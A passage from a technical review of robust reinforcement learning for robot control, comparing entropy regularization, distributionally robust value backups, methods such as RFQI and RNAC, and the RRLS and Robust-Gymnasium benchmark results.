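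An adversary that distorted observations during training raised PPO's average score in 7 of the 20. A bonus for random behavior raised it in 18. Reducing the network from 64 units per layer to 16 raised it in all 20. Many of these differences are small compared with the spread between runs, but some are large. When Walker2d's mass, friction, gravity and wind changed, PPO scored 2,114 on its own, 1,086 with the adversary, 3,272 with the bonus and 2,316 with the smaller network.

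Simple changes to standard training can therefore improve robustness, and researchers can easily overlook them when comparing methods. If a robust method beats a large, unregularized PPO network, a smaller network trained with standard PPO might have beaten that large network too.

### Why random behavior can protect a policy

The bonus for random behavior has a theory behind it. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, of which SAC is the best-known example, maximizes reward plus the entropy of the policy's choices, a measure of how random they are:

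$$J(\pi;p,r)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

Here *p* is the transition distribution, *T* is the episode length and α is the weight on the entropy. A policy trained this way tends to learn several routes to the goal, and some may still work after the environment changes.

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, turned this intuition into a theorem. For positive rewards and α = 1, they proved that

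$$\min_{\tilde p\in\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)} J(\pi;\tilde p,r)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J(\pi;p,\bar r)+\log T\big),\qquad \bar r=\tfrac1T\log r+\mathcal{H}[s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t]$$

The left side is the worst case over a set of altered dynamics. The right side contains an ordinary maximum-entropy objective in the nominal model, so training that raises this objective also raises a lower bound on the worst case. However, training must use the pessimistic reward *r̄*, not the reward *r* that the engineer cares about. Computing *r̄* generally requires knowing how random the environment is in each state.

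The set contains every altered transition distribution *p̃* whose expected total penalty stays within a budget ε:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t}\log\iint \frac{p(s'\mid s_t,a')}{\tilde p(s'\mid s_t,a')}\,da'\,ds'\right]\le\varepsilon$$

The penalty is high when *p̃* gives a low probability to transitions that were likely in training. An adversary can use its budget, ε, to make large changes in a few states or small changes in many. With discrete actions, ε is at least *T* times the policy's average entropy, so this guaranteed minimum is larger for more random policies.

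A one-dimensional example from Eysenbach and Levine shows how unusual this set is. In training, the next state has Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The adversary raises the standard deviation to √2 and shifts the average next state by β. States and actions run from −10 to 10, and the penalty per step is ½β² + log(8√π) + log 20. With a budget of 10 per step, the adversary can therefore shift the average by up to about 2.9. It can't make any change of this form if the budget is below 5.6. If it shifted the state without also increasing the noise, the penalty would be infinite.

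The set may therefore exclude the dynamics of a robot with a slightly heavier leg, as a total variation ball may. The theorem also requires the dynamics to have finite entropy, which rules out deterministic simulators with continuous states. Eysenbach and Levine say they don't know how their set relates to more standard sets.

In one of their experiments, a simulated arm had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the most harmful displacement of the hole. Both standard and maximum-entropy policies handled small displacements. At 1.5 and 2 centimeters only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded, and beyond that both failed. In another experiment, they moved a puck partway through a pushing task, and only the policy with the largest entropy weight withstood large displacements. These tests appear to have used the tasks' ordinary rewards, so they illustrate the theorem's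 idea but don't test its bound.

Eysenbach and Levine also changed robots' masses and compared maximum-entropy training with two adversarial methods, PR-MDP and NR-MDP. Maximum-entropy training with a large entropy weight was at least competitive with them. The adversarial methods used an older base algorithm, DDPG, so Eysenbach and Levine tested whether this explained the result by giving them larger networks, a second value estimate or more exploration. These changes mostly made little difference, although a larger network made PR-MDP the best method on Hopper at high masses.

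In a follow-up, *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) trained ten PPO policies at each of five entropy levels to control chaotic systems. They found a link between the entropy bonus and robustness to noisy observations. They measured robustness by the relative drop in performance under noise, not by the performance itself.

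Entropy does not explain the cart-pole results well. SAC was the maximum-entropy algorithm there, and PPO was often the more robust of the two.

### The reply from the robust side

These tasks may be too simple to show the benefits of robust training. A cart-pole has four state variables and one motor, and any policy that balances it, however it was trained, must continually correct small errors. EPOpt's gains over PPO on Hopper and HalfCheetah suggest that robust training may matter more for complicated bodies, although the quadrotor results suggest otherwise.

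A stronger objection is that the robust algorithms may have been poorly tuned. RARL's results depended heavily on the strength of its opponent. Packer and colleagues searched over learning rates and other general settings for every algorithm, but fixed the share of worst episodes that EPOpt trains on at a tenth. Choosing the settings with the best training score, as experimenters usually do, may also discard the robust ones. Across seven variants of PPO, Zhao and colleagues found that higher training scores went with lower test scores in 18 of 20 combinations of task and test.

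The objection that the disturbances were mild is less convincing, because Glossop and colleagues increased theirs until every agent failed, and Packer and colleagues chose extreme ranges in which policies trained on the default version of the environment would fail. Mild disturbances do explain some individual ties, such as the one between PPO and RAP under action noise.

The closest recent work to a replication is a 2026 study by Chen and colleagues, which covers more methods and larger robots. They measured gains relative to the base algorithms and found that robust methods did better on average, though both robust and standard methods got markedly worse as the shifts grew.

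## Distributionally robust value learning in simulation and on a wheeled robot

Robust MPO computed its training targets from three simulators that engineers had chosen in advance. Distributionally robust methods replace those simulators with a ball of transition distributions around the nominal one. The learner uses data only from the nominal simulator, or from a fixed log of past transitions, and computes the worst case with an exact formula. The formula's effect depends on how random the simulator is, and the standard simulated robots are deterministic.

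### The worst-case backup

Like robust MPO, these methods change the training target for an action's value, an update also called a backup. Where the standard backup uses the expected value of the next state, the robust one uses the lowest expected value over the ball 𝒫ₛ,ₐ:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma\inf_{q\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim q}[V(s')],\qquad V(s')=\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$$

Each round of this update reduces the largest error to at most γ times its previous size, so the values converge to a single solution. Chi and colleagues describe the same reduction for the standard backup. For the robust version, *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that at least one deterministic policy achieves the best worst-case value in every state.

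The difficulty is the infimum. The ball contains infinitely many distributions, and the learner has samples from only one of them.

### The KL formula and a worked example

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is a common way to define the ball. It measures how far a distribution *q* departs from the nominal *P*⁰ by the average of log(*q*/*P*⁰) under *q*. For a KL ball of radius ρ, Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DR-SAC*, use the dual formula

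$$\inf_{q:\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|P^0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\sup_{\beta>0}\left\{-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P^0}\!\left[e^{-V/\beta}\right]-\beta\rho\right\}$$

The right side needs only nominal samples and a search over one number, β. It follows from an inequality that holds for every *q* and every positive β:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[V]+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(q\|P^0)\;\ge\;-\beta\log\mathbb{E}_{P^0}\!\left[e^{-V/\beta}\right]$$

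The divergence is at most ρ inside the ball, so subtracting βρ from the right side gives a lower bound on the expected value. Every β gives such a bound, and the highest one equals the worst-case expected value.

The first term of the dual is an average that gives extra weight to low values. It approaches the ordinary average as β grows and the lowest possible value as β shrinks toward zero. The second term, −βρ, penalizes a large β more heavily when the ball's radius ρ is larger, which moves the solution toward the lowest value.

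Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 with 99 percent probability and to a failure worth 0 otherwise. The nominal average is 99. At ρ = 0.05 the best β is about 57, which makes the first term 97.3 and the second −2.9. The worst-case value is therefore about 94.5, the average the action would have if it failed 5.5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent.

### Failures that never happen in training

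The next table repeats the calculation for rarer failures and adds a total variation ball, assuming that failure is the worst state.

| Nominal failure probability | KL ball, ρ = 0.05 | KL ball, ρ = 0.5 | Total variation ball, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | 22% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 2.3% | 13% | 5.1% |
| One in a million | 0.6% | 5.1% | 5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |

A distribution *q* in a KL ball around *P*⁰ can make a one-in-a-million failure thousands of times more likely. But it can't give any probability to an outcome that *P*⁰ rules out, because the divergence would then be infinite, however large the ball's radius. Huang, Kang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Actor–Critic Learning under Transport and Divergence Uncertainty* that the chi-square divergence has the same limit. Total variation and Wasserstein balls allow outcomes that *P*⁰ rules out.

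The limit matters most in a deterministic simulator, where each action has exactly one possible next state. A KL ball around that outcome contains no others, so the robust backup is identical to the standard one at any radius.

A total variation ball avoids the limit because it lets up to a share ρ of the probability move to any state, however far away. Wasserstein distance also counts how far the probability moves. A Wasserstein ball of radius 0.05 lets every next state shift by 0.05, or 5 percent of the probability shift by a full unit. It can therefore include the dynamics of a robot with a slightly heavier leg, which a small total variation ball cannot. But the learner needs a sensible measure of distance between states and must search near each sampled state for a bad one.

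Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, describe an "information deficit", in which the deployment environment may lead to states the learner never visited in training. They work with KL and chi-square balls partly because the problem doesn't arise there. These balls leave out the unvisited states, but a real robot can still reach them. Even within a KL ball, rare outcomes take many samples to learn about. The number of samples in their guarantee grows in inverse proportion to the smallest positive transition probability under the best robust policy.

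Practical algorithms handle unsampled transitions by adding information. Some assume a known failure state and include transitions to it in the worst case. Cui and colleagues train a generative model on recorded transitions and draw new next states from it, which can include states missing from the data. Other algorithms add noise to the simulator so that each action has several possible outcomes to reweight.

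### Robust fitted Q-iteration on recorded data

Panaganti, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Offline Data*, introduced robust fitted Q-iteration (RFQI), which learns from a fixed dataset. Its base algorithm, fitted Q-iteration (FQI), repeatedly fits a network to backup targets computed from the data. RFQI uses a total variation ball and assumes a fail state, such as a robot that has fallen and can't get up, which is worth zero and from which nothing leads out. The worst case is then

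$$\inf_{q}\mathbb{E}_q[V]=\max_{\tau\ge 0}\left\{\mathbb{E}_{P^0}[\min(V,\tau)]-\rho\tau\right\}$$

The cap τ limits the value of the best next states, and the second term subtracts the value lost by moving a share ρ of the probability from τ to zero. In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.05 and τ = 100, the result is 99 − 5 = 94. A separate network learns τ for all states and actions together, since solving for each τ individually would take too long.

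The experiments used simulated cart-pole, Hopper and HalfCheetah tasks. The cart-pole data came from a PPO policy that took random actions 30 percent of the time. One Hopper dataset came from a SAC policy with the same share of random actions, and the other datasets were public benchmarks recorded from partly trained policies. FQI and RFQI learned from the same data in each experiment. The other baselines were DQN, TD3 and the soft-robust method of *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018), which all trained online.

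When the cart-pole's actions had a 40 percent chance of being disturbed, RFQI earned 75 percent more reward than FQI and about as much as the soft-robust method. On Hopper, with the stiffness of the foot joint raised from 0 to 15, FQI earned about 1,400 and RFQI 3,200. In a test with the public Hopper data, FQI earned 1,400 and RFQI 3,000 when joint damping changed by 30 percent. On HalfCheetah, when one parameter changed by more than 50 percent, RFQI stayed near 5,500 while FQI fell to 4,300.

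RFQI did only about as well as FQI when Panaganti and colleagues changed Hopper's motor range or thigh stiffness, or HalfCheetah's joint damping or joint friction. They suspect that the data contained too little information about the effects of these parameters.

The cart-pole test lies inside the assumed ball. If at most 40 percent of actions are disturbed, at least 60 percent of the probability stays where it was, so the total variation distance is at most 0.4, which is within RFQI's radius of 0.5. The joint tests lie outside the ball because these simulators are deterministic, and the ball then excludes even small physical changes. RFQI's guarantee therefore doesn't cover its large gains on Hopper.

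They may also have a simpler explanation. With only one possible next state, the formula for the worst case reduces to (1 − ρ)*V*(*s*′), and the robust backup becomes

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow r(s,a)+\gamma(1-\rho)\,V(s')$$

This is standard FQI with a lower discount factor. At γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.5, the effective discount is 0.495, so a reward ten steps ahead keeps less than a thousandth of its value, compared with 90 percent at a discount of 0.99. Panaganti and colleagues ran both methods at γ = 0.99. The trained networks only approximate this solution, but FQI with a discount of 0.495 would have been an informative control. Some of RFQI's gain may come from planning over a much shorter horizon, which could be safer when data are limited.

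### Robust natural actor-critic in simulation

In *Natural Actor-Critic for Robust Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) built their method, RNAC, on PPO. They argue that KL-type balls are impractical for large problems because the dual problem must be solved separately for each state and action. They designed two other uncertainty sets for which a few samples give an unbiased estimate of the worst case.

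For the first set, called double sampling, the simulator draws two next states for the same action. The backup uses their average value minus a penalty for disagreement:

$$r+\gamma\left(\tfrac12\big(V(s'_1)+V(s'_2)\big)-\delta\,\big|V(s'_1)-V(s'_2)\big|\right)$$

Zhou and colleagues used a radius of δ = 1/6, which gives the lower value a weight of two-thirds and the higher value a weight of one-third. Next states worth 100 and 70 therefore count as 80 instead of their average, 85. This pessimism is mild and raises a 1 percent failure probability only to about 1.3 percent. In a deterministic simulator, the two samples would be the same and the penalty would be zero, so Zhou and colleagues added random noise of up to 0.005 to each motor command.

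The second set uses an integral probability metric, a distance defined through a chosen class of functions. With a linear value function, its worst case is the nominal value minus δ times the size of the function's weights. This penalty works without randomness, but it is the same for every state and action, so in the linear case it doesn't change which action looks best. The neural network version used a similar penalty on network weights, with δ = 10⁻⁵. Its benefits seem more likely to come from regularization, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments with smaller PPO networks, than from preparation for a worst case.

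Zhou and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah for three million steps and averaged the results over 30 seeded runs. They then raised the stiffness of Hopper's leg joint from 0 to as much as 50 and of Walker2d's foot joint from 0 to 40, and cut the range of HalfCheetah's back motors to as little as 30 percent. RNAC's reward fell much more slowly than plain PPO's as these changes grew. In the nominal model, the double-sampling version of RNAC scored slightly lower than PPO, while the metric version matched or sometimes beat PPO.

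All of these tests lie outside the assumed sets. The set for double sampling, for example, only reweights the outcomes of tiny motor noise, and no reweighting makes a joint stiff. The gains are evidence of useful transfer to a different kind of shift, but the theory doesn't explain them.

Comparisons with other baselines make the advantage look smaller. On Hopper, SAC withstood reduced gravity about as well as RNAC, although it lost reward faster when the leg joint stiffened. On HalfCheetah, SAC scored above 14,000 in a setting where all the PPO-based methods stayed below 3,000. For that robot, switching from PPO to SAC would help far more than making PPO robust.

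### The TurtleBot test

Zhou and colleagues also tested RNAC on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. It drove forward at a fixed 15 centimeters per second, and the policy controlled only how fast it turned. The policy observed the distance and direction to a target within two meters. They trained in Gazebo, a robot simulator, for 400 epochs and kept the policy with the highest speed for each method.

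The turning command ranged from −2 to 2. For the double-sampling version and its PPO baseline, training added random noise between −0.5 and 0.5 to each command, and the test added noise between 1.0 and 1.5. The test noise therefore always pushed the robot in the same direction, by about 54 degrees per second on average. A policy could still steer against the push, since a full command in the other direction was stronger. The metric version trained without noise and was tested with the same noise as the others.

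| Training method | Targets reached, first comparison | Targets reached, second comparison |
|---|---|---|
| RNAC | 100% (double sampling) | 100% (metric) |
| Action noise envelope | 67.5% | 13% |
| Dynamics randomization | 9% | 2% |
| PPO | 0% | 0% |

The action noise envelope is an older technique that adds noise to actions during training. How well it and dynamics randomization work depends on the ranges used in training, which Zhou and colleagues do not give. Their low scores are therefore weak evidence against either technique.

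The test shift is outside the range that double sampling assumes. Training and test both added noise to the command, but the two noise ranges do not overlap. Nearly every next state in the test therefore had probability zero in training, and no reweighting of the training noise can produce the test noise. For the metric version, the shift is of a different kind, because training had no noise.

The plotted paths come from Gazebo, and the success rates appear to as well. The evidence from the physical robot is a video in which RNAC reaches the target and the standard policy fails. The video shows that the policy can work on hardware under this disturbance, but Zhou and colleagues do not report the number of physical trials, so we can't estimate a physical success rate. The experimenters also created the main disturbance, so the test provides little evidence about the ordinary differences between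 Gazebo and a real TurtleBot.

### Choosing the radius

The radius ρ has no direct physical meaning, so an engineer who knows that a payload may add two kilograms can't simply convert this into a value of ρ. Huang and colleagues also warn that equal radii may not describe comparable changes under different distance measures.

Panaganti and colleagues tried radii from 0.2 to 0.6 and found 0.5 best on the cart-pole and Hopper and 0.3 best on HalfCheetah. If they judged this by performance under the perturbations, RFQI had a parameter tuned to the tests and FQI, which has no radius, did not. *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows how much the best radius depends on the test. On a simulated Hopper, a small radius was enough at a noise level of 0.05. At a noise level of 0.2, a radius of 1 gave poor results, and increasing it to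 20 or 50 restored performance. These radii are on that method's own scale, and a designer would need to know the deployment noise to choose among them.

Choosing the radius from measured errors is less circular. *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026), which covers optimization in general, sets the radius near a high quantile of the model's past prediction errors and penalizes needlessly large ambiguity sets. A robotics team could do something similar with hardware logs, but it would need enough of them to estimate the rare large errors, which matter most.

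A large radius causes problems because the worst case applies at every step. With the 1 percent failure probability per step from the worked example, a robot has an 82 percent chance of surviving 20 steps in the nominal model, but only 32 percent in the worst case at ρ = 0.05. Once ρ reaches about 4.6, the KL ball includes certain failure, and the action's value drops to zero. If every available action carries some such risk, their values give the policy little basis for choosing among them.

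Exact results on this cost exist for simple systems. *The Price of Distributional Robustness in Linear Quadratic Control* (2026) compares a robust controller with one that knows the true distribution, for linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Its bound on the robust controller's extra cost grows linearly with the Wasserstein radius when the radius is small, and at most quadratically when it is larger. Too small a radius can also hurt performance. In simulated control tasks, *Offline Reinforcement Learning via Inverse Optimization* (2025) found that a very small radius gave the same controller as no robustness, and that raising it to a tuned value steadily lowered the long-run cost.

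Convergence proofs often require smaller radii than experimenters use. For double sampling, Zhou and colleagues show that a radius below (1 − γ)/(2γ), or about 0.005 at γ = 0.99, is sufficient for convergence. The condition is not necessary, and training still worked when they used 1/6, about 33 times that bound. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Wang and Si, 2025) likewise proves its guarantees for KL balls only when the radius is sufficiently small.

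### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Cui and colleagues applied the KL formula to SAC, using recorded data. Their method, DR-SAC, trains one network to predict the best β for every state and action. It also trains a variational autoencoder, a type of generative model, to supply the next states. They tested DR-SAC on five simulated tasks, and their main baseline was plain SAC in the same implementation.

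DR-SAC scored 35 percent higher than SAC when the pendulum's length was 20 percent off its nominal value. In LunarLander, where a craft must land softly, DR-SAC averaged 240 after a 20 percent change in engine power, while every other method fell below 180. With 30 percent less power, it scored 9.8 times as much as SAC, but LunarLander scores can be close to zero or negative, so this ratio exaggerates the improvement. On HalfCheetah, the most complex of the five robots, DR-SAC stayed above 6,300 as the damping of the back joints varied by up to 50 percent, while SAC fell below 5,950, which makes DR-SAC's gain roughly 6 percent.

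HalfCheetah raises the same problem as before, because its dynamics are deterministic and the exact KL ball contains only the nominal model. DR-SAC can differ from SAC there only because its generative model produces some spread in the next states, so its robustness depends partly on the model's errors. On the pendulum, replacing the autoencoder with a diffusion model gave similar robustness, but replacing it with a normalizing flow made performance unstable even without a perturbation.

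The same experiments included RFQI, which performed poorly on the pendulum and HalfCheetah even in the unmodified environments. Cui and colleagues suspect a mismatch between their data, which included random actions, and RFQI's restriction to actions like those in the data. Where RFQI did work, it took 93 to 238 minutes to train on three tasks, compared with 4 to 36 minutes for DR-SAC.

Other recent experiments used much smaller problems. Ghosh and colleagues tested their algorithm on a gambling game and on Frozen Lake, a small grid world with slippery ice. Both are random by design, so a KL ball contains real alternatives to the original model, but neither resembles a robot with continuous motion. Huang and colleagues' November 2026 work covers continuous states and four types of ball, but is entirely theoretical. *RobustRLlib* has since used larger simulated robots to compare robust methods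 that learn from recorded data, and RAMU, a related method, has run on a physical quadruped.

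## Two benchmark suites: RRLS and Robust-Gymnasium

Most of the experiments so far used tasks and disturbances their experimenters chose, which makes the results hard to compare. A benchmark suite fixes both in advance, so anyone can run an algorithm on them. For the 2024 suite RRLS, Zouitine and colleagues changed the bodies of a few simulated robots and the floors under them, then compared standard, randomized and robust methods. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) covers many more tasks and disturbances, but its experiments never compare a robust method with a standard one under the same conditions.

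### Three parameters at a time

RRLS has six MuJoCo tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker, HumanoidStandup and the inverted pendulum. Each task has uncertainty sets in which one or two physical parameters vary, and all but the pendulum also have three-parameter sets. Zouitine and colleagues ran their comparison on the three-parameter sets, which are the hardest, and left out the pendulum.

| Task | What varies | Ranges in the set | Reference values |
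|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | mass of torso, front left leg, front right leg | 0.1–3.0, 0.01–3.0, 0.01–3.0 | 0.33, 0.04, 0.06 |
| HalfCheetah | friction, torso mass, back thigh mass | 0.1–4.0, 0.1–7.0, 0.1–3.0 | 0.4, 6.36, 1.53 |
| Hopper | friction, torso mass, thigh mass | 0.1–3.0, 0.1–3.0, 0.1–4.0 | 1.00, 3.53, 3.93 |
| HumanoidStandup | mass of torso, right foot, left thigh | 0.1–16.0, 0.1–5.0, 0.1–8.0 | 8.32, 1.77, 4.53 |
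| Walker | friction, torso mass, thigh mass | 0.1–4.0, 0.1–5.0, 0.1–6.0 | 0.7, 3.53, 3.93 |

These ranges are very wide and are not centered on the reference values. Ant's front left leg can weigh up to 75 times its reference mass, and nearly all of Ant's range lies above the reference values. Hopper's reference torso mass, 3.53, is above its test range, so every Hopper in the test has a lighter torso than the one plain TD3 trained with. As in the robust MPO experiments, the choice of nominal model makes the tests harder for the standard method.

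For the test, the suite takes evenly spaced values from each parameter's range and builds one environment for every combination. Ten values for each of three parameters, for example, would give 1,000 environments. Each trained policy runs for five episodes in every environment, with mass and friction held constant during a run.

Domain randomization and M2TD3 train on the same set that the test grid covers, so every test is a shift inside the range they assume. Plain TD3 assumes no such range, so the same tests are a different kind of shift for it.

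### How M2TD3 and NR-MDP train

M2TD3, short for max-min TD3, gives the value network *Q* an extra input, the physical parameters *p*:

$$Q(s,a,p)\approx\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma V_p(s')\big]$$

Training then alternates between two steps. First, an adversary uses the gradient of *Q* to move *p*, within the uncertainty set, toward the values that look worst for the current policy. The second step updates the policy to raise *Q* at those values. For example, if *Q* is lowest for an ant with a heavy front leg, the policy updates concentrate on heavy legs. M2TD3 searches a continuous range, whereas Robust MPO took the worst of three simulators. The policy receives only the robot's state, so it can run on a robot whose mass is unknown.

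NR-MDP, short for noisy action robust MDP, leaves the body alone and gives an opponent partial control of the motors. If the policy chooses action *a* and the opponent chooses *ā*, the robot executes

$$a_{\text{executed}}=\alpha\,a+(1-\alpha)\,\bar a$$

With α = 0.9, if the policy outputs full forward torque and the opponent outputs full backward torque, the applied torque is 80 percent of full forward torque. Mass and friction stay at their reference values throughout training, so the grid tests NR-MDP on a kind of shift different from the one it was trained on.

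RARL is harder to classify because Zouitine and colleagues do not specify which adversary it trained against. RRLS includes force ranges like those of Pinto and colleagues, but also an adversary that changes masses and friction directly.

### The scores and their spread

To average over tasks with very different reward scales, Zouitine and colleagues rescaled each score *v* so that plain TD3 gets 0 and M2TD3 gets 1:

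$$\text{normalized score}=\frac{v-v_{\text{TD3}}}{|v_{\text{M2TD3}}-v_{\text{TD3}}|}$$

The table shows averages over the five tasks. The number after each ± is the standard deviation over ten seeds, also averaged over the tasks.

| Method | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 0 ± 0.60 | 0 ± 0.68 |
| Domain randomization | 0.52 ± 1.16 | 1.68 ± 0.72 |
| M2TD3 | 1 ± 1.01 | 1 ± 0.59 |
| RARL | 0.33 ± 0.73 | −0.30 ± 0.71 |
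| NR-MDP | −0.58 ± 0.45 | −0.58 ± 0.15 |

In the worst case, M2TD3 leads domain randomization by 0.48, but the spread of each method's scores is more than twice that. Most of the spread comes from HumanoidStandup, where M2TD3 beat TD3 by about 7,300 points but its own scores had a standard deviation of about 24,300. Dividing the scores by this small, uncertain lead inflates every number for that task. HumanoidStandup also accounts for most of NR-MDP's worst-case score of −0.58, which would be about −0.2 without that task.

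The raw scores for the other four tasks are more informative.

| Task | TD3, worst | Randomization, worst | M2TD3, worst | TD3, average | Randomization, average | M2TD3, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −124 | 20 | 2,323 | 2,600 | 7,501 | 5,577 |
| HalfCheetah | −546 | 2,211 | 2,032 | 2,351 | 6,170 | 4,001 |
| Hopper | 69 | 245 | 274 | 733 | 1,688 | 1,193 |
| Walker | 114 | 1,318 | 2,214 | 2,965 | 4,611 | 4,311 |

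Dividing a standard deviation by √10 gives a rough standard error for a mean of ten seeds. By this measure, M2TD3's worst-case lead over plain TD3 is clear on all four tasks. Its lead over domain randomization is clear only on Ant, where it is 2,303 points with a standard error of about 240. On Walker the lead is 896 points with a standard error of about 490, which is suggestive at best. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, the two methods are too close to separate. So there is good evidence that robust training beats standard training inside the range, but the evidence that the worst-case objective adds something beyond varied training comes largely from Ant.

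Domain randomization's lead in average performance is more reliable. It is clear on Ant, HalfCheetah and Hopper, but within the noise on Walker and the humanoid.

RARL beat domain randomization in the worst case only on Ant and HumanoidStandup. (The paper's text mistakenly reverses this result, but its tables of raw and normalized scores both support it.) On HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker, RARL had a better worst-case score than TD3 but a lower average score. Zouitine and colleagues see this as an example of how robust training can produce policies of little practical use.

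### Why each objective wins its own column

M2TD3 and domain randomization each do best on the score they were built to optimize. On Ant, M2TD3 scored about 1,900 points lower than domain randomization on average and about 2,300 points higher in the worst case. A single policy has to control every ant in the set, and a gait that works with very heavy front legs is probably slower than necessary when the legs are light.

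Sampling makes the difference larger. Under domain randomization, the chance that all three of Ant's masses fall in the heaviest tenth of their ranges is one in a thousand, so these heavy ants barely affect training, even if the policy performs worst on them. In that case, M2TD3's adversary would move toward those masses and keep returning to them until the policy improved there.

On HalfCheetah, domain randomization did at least as well as M2TD3 in the worst case and much better on average. Zouitine and colleagues suggest that this robot gains little from worst-case training because it stays well balanced even when mass or friction changes. If so, worst-case training matters most for robots that fail in a few particular conditions, and an engineer may not know in advance whether a robot is one of them.

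The two approaches can also be combined. *Bootstrapping Expectiles in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes keeping domain randomization's sampling of the whole set and making the value estimates more pessimistic.

### NR-MDP away from its own opponent

NR-MDP gives the clearest evidence about transfer to another kind of shift. After training, Zouitine and colleagues ran each NR-MDP policy against its own opponent and on the grid, where the body and floor changed but no opponent interfered.

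| Task | Against its own opponent | Average on the grid | Worst on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5,580 | 4,198 | −745 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,990 | 1,389 | −819 |
| Hopper | 3,140 | 340 | 6 |
| Walker | 5,170 | 1,501 | 16 |

NR-MDP had clearly learned the tasks and could handle the interference it trained with. But its average on the grid was lower than plain TD3's on every task except Ant, and its worst-case score was lower on all five. Training against adversarial interference with the motors did not prepare these robots for different bodies, and seems to have made most of them worse at handling the change. This fits Vinitsky and colleagues' point about the limits of action disturbances.

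Another possible cause of RARL's low score on the HalfCheetah grid is that its opponent was too strong during training. RARL scored about −74 against that opponent, so it had hardly learned to run. If so, the low grid score reflects a failure of training and is little evidence about transfer. Zouitine and colleagues caution against ranking RARL and NR-MDP by their scores against their own opponents, because the two methods trained on different uncertainty sets.

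### Other results on these tasks

*Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) reports worst-case results for two- and three-parameter versions of some of the same robots, again with ten seeds. M2TD3 beat domain randomization on both versions of Ant and on the two-parameter versions of HalfCheetah and Hopper. On the three-parameter HalfCheetah, domain randomization was slightly ahead, 1.09 to 0.93 in the paper's units, a difference within the noise. These results are close to the pattern in RRLS.

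The same experiments suggest that M2TD3's score is a low target on Hopper. On the two-parameter version, IWOCS, which breaks the robust problem into a series of ordinary ones, scored 32.7, while M2TD3 scored 5.3. IWOCS did worse than M2TD3 on the four other tasks just mentioned. A normalized score of 1 in RRLS therefore means only that a method matched M2TD3, which on Hopper earned 274 points in its worst run and 1,193 on average.

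*Time-Constrained Robust MDPs* (2024) contains exactly the same raw M2TD3 scores as RRLS, so it is not an independent replication. It adds a version of M2TD3 whose adversary can change the environment only gradually. This version raised the worst-case score on HalfCheetah from 2,032 to 3,287 but lowered it on Ant from 2,323 to −271. The adversary's speed evidently has a large effect on worst-case scores, even though mass and friction never change during a test run.

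None of these results shows how M2TD3 or domain randomization performs outside the set used in training. An experimenter could test this in RRLS without any new environments by training on the one-parameter set for Ant, in which only the torso mass varies, and testing on the three-parameter set, in which the masses of the front legs also vary.

### Disruptions at every stage

Robust-Gymnasium covers several things that can go wrong, including a change of body. Gu and colleagues add modules called disruptors, which can interfere at four points.

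| What the disruptor changes | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | the agent receives a distorted state | sensor noise |
| Reward | the learner receives a distorted reward | random noise on the reward |
| Action | the robot executes something other than the chosen action | motor noise |
| Environment | the dynamics or the workspace change | stronger gravity, a longer torso, a second robot arm in the way |

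Robust-Gymnasium includes more than sixty tasks from eleven existing collections. They range from driving a racing car and solving simple mazes to controlling robot arms, dexterous hands and a humanoid. Some involve several agents or a limit on unsafe behavior. Users can combine disruptors, choose between random and adversarial disturbances, and set how often they occur, though not every task supports every disruptor.

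One of the adversaries is a large language model, which receives the current state and reward and returns a falsified state. When it attacked every 100 steps on Ant, it lowered PPO's reward more than uniform random noise did. Attacks every 500 steps lowered the reward less.

### Disruption in training or only at test

Gu and colleagues use two procedures, which they call in-training and post-training. In the in-training procedure, the disruptor operates during both training and testing. In the post-training procedure, they train the policy without disruption and then test it with disruption.

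Only the second procedure tests transfer to unfamiliar conditions. When the disruptor acts during training, every test shift falls inside the assumed range, so the score reflects how well the algorithm can learn under a disturbance that engineers can simulate in advance.

The post-training results are for PPO on HalfCheetah, with Gaussian noise added to observations or actions. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) converted the scores into percentage losses in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*.

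| Noise added only at test | Standard deviation | Return | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 5,751 | – |
| On observations | 0.10 | 901 | 84% |
| On observations | 0.15 | 616 | 89% |
| On actions | 0.10 | 3,790 | 34% |
| On actions | 0.15 | 3,072 | 47% |

PPO lost most of its performance with noise in its observations and about a third to a half with noise in its actions. But Wibowo and colleagues point out that noise with the same standard deviation is not necessarily equally disruptive in both cases, so the table doesn't establish that sensor noise is generally more harmful.

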